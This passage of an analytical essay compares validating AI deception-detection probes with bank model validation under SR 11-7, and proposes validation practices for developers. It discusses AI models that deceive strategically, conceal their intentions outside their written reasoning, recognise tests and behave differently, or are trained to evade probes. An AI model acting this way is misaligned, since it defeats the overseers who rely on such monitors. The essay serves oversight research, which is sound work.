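Banks see thousands of loan defaults a year, but nobody has a comparable record of AI models that deceived strategically. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label, and that current models may not deceive strategically at all in ordinary use. Taking labels from a model's written reasoning helps only when the model writes down its intention. A probe that passes a test based on those labels might detect written plans to deceive and miss unwritten ones.

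Banks have also had to validate models without outcomes to check them against, and SR 11-7 called for compensating controls in those cases. A developer could similarly release the model to fewer users or not give it access to tools that can do irreversible damage. This answers the objection only in part, because such controls reduce the possible harm without showing whether the probe works.

Planted cases may also differ from deception that arises by accident. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 models probably still resemble models that someone has told to lie, and that all of them come from two closely related base models. To label an answer as a lie, researchers must also show that the model believes something else. They can therefore plant only lies that are detectable in some other way, and the lies that developers should worry about most might not be.

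A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a probe that misses planted lies will probably miss natural ones too, while catching planted lies only suggests that it might catch natural ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model deceives, and the probe never raises a false alarm. If the probe really misses 9.5% of deceptive models, a negative result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it misses 70% of naturally deceptive models, the chance falls only to about 7%. The developer can't tell from a test with 30 planted cases which miss rate applies. Outsiders could make the test more realistic by training models to evade the probe, which Cooney and colleagues consider an important next step.

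An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested. Nagaraj and Lee write that this has "no banking analogue". The nearest parallel may be the biased lending model that Slack and colleagues built to recognize artificial cases, but they designed that behavior deliberately and it was visible in the code. An AI model might learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, and nobody could find the reason by reading its weights.

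Validators can reduce this problem by hiding planted cases among ordinary requests and by running the probe on a sample of real use after release. If the probe's scores are much higher in real use than in testing, someone should find out why. Similar scores don't rule out a problem, because the model might conceal the same thing in both settings or the probe might not work in either.

Qualified validators are scarce, and many of them learned the field at the companies whose claims they would check. Bank validators had a milder version of this problem, since they often knew the people who built the models and worked for the same bank. The research on deception probes suggests that some qualified people work outside the developers. Gupta and colleagues work at a Swiss university, and Cooney and colleagues at a government institute. Smith and colleagues work for a developer and still published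 a paper that casts doubt on a tool developers would like to have. People with ties to developers can therefore produce good criticism, especially of methods in general. It is harder to know whether they would be as frank about a particular product just before its release.

Developers also face much less pressure than banks to act on criticism. No US agency can demand that a developer fix a weak probe the way bank examiners can demand that a bank fix a weak model. SR 11-7 wasn't binding, but examiners could press banks to follow it. Without similar pressure, an AI developer can accept a validator's report and release the model anyway.

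Validators of interpretability claims have one advantage that bank validators lacked. JPMorgan's VaR model relaxed the traders' limit whether or not anyone outside the bank believed it, but a developer publishes an interpretability claim to convince others. If an outsider shows that the probe misses half of the planted cases, readers can disregard the claim without the developer's consent. The outsider needs only access and the right to publish. Outsiders can keep a bad claim from persuading people in this way, but they can't stop the model's release.

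Gupta and colleagues argue that weak evidence can justify precautions as long as nobody describes it as strong. They are responding to the concern that strict standards of evidence are dangerous, and they note that tobacco and fossil fuel regulation came late partly because opponents kept asking for more evidence. For a deception probe, their argument means requiring less proof to act on an alarm than to trust the absence of one, because an unconfirmed alarm may delay a release by a few days, while misplaced trust in a probe that raised no alarm could put a dangerous model into wide use.

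### What to change and what to leave behind

Fixed yearly reviews are too slow for AI models that change several times a year, and they can waste effort on claims about models nobody uses anymore. SR 26-2 already lets the timing of validation depend on how much and how often a model changes. For a probe, validators could repeat the main tests whenever the AI model is trained further, the threshold changes, or someone decides to rely on the probe for something new. A short set of planted cases could run automatically after smaller updates, followed by a full validation if the results get worse.

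Completeness scores should be dropped too, because they don't show how hard the tests were. The miss rate on cases that outsiders chose is much more informative, as is the number of independent cases used to calculate it.

SR 11-7's appeal to "sound industry practice" also needs changing. It made some sense in banking, where lenders had decades of experience with credit models, but deception probes have no comparable history. Several developers might use the same weak method because it was the first one available, so use by other developers shouldn't count in a method's favor until the method has passed tests like those above.

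AI developers would do most good by publishing how often validation changed a decision. SR 11-7 treated such changes as evidence that a bank's validators had influence, but banks kept their records of them private. For each release, an AI developer could list the interpretability claims it relied on, those validators rejected or narrowed, and what it did as a result. This proposal and the additions below are again inferences from the banks' experience.

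Suppose one developer submits 40 claims over two years, and its validators approve them all without changes. Another submits 12. Its validators reject three, and the company delays a release after its probe misses 9 of 60 planted cases. Outsiders have better reason to trust the second developer's approved claims, even though its tools look worse.

Developers could manipulate this record by submitting weak claims they never intended to use, just so validators would reject them. Counting only the claims a developer cites in its case for release would make this harder. The record should also include the reason for each change, so that readers can identify trivial changes.

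A record with no changes would still leave readers unsure whether the validators can recognize a bad probe. Outsiders could test this by occasionally adding a worthless probe to the ones under review, such as one trained on examples with shuffled labels. Validators who approve half of such probes would have only about a 3% chance of rejecting five in a row. Publishing the results would not reveal how the developer builds its models.
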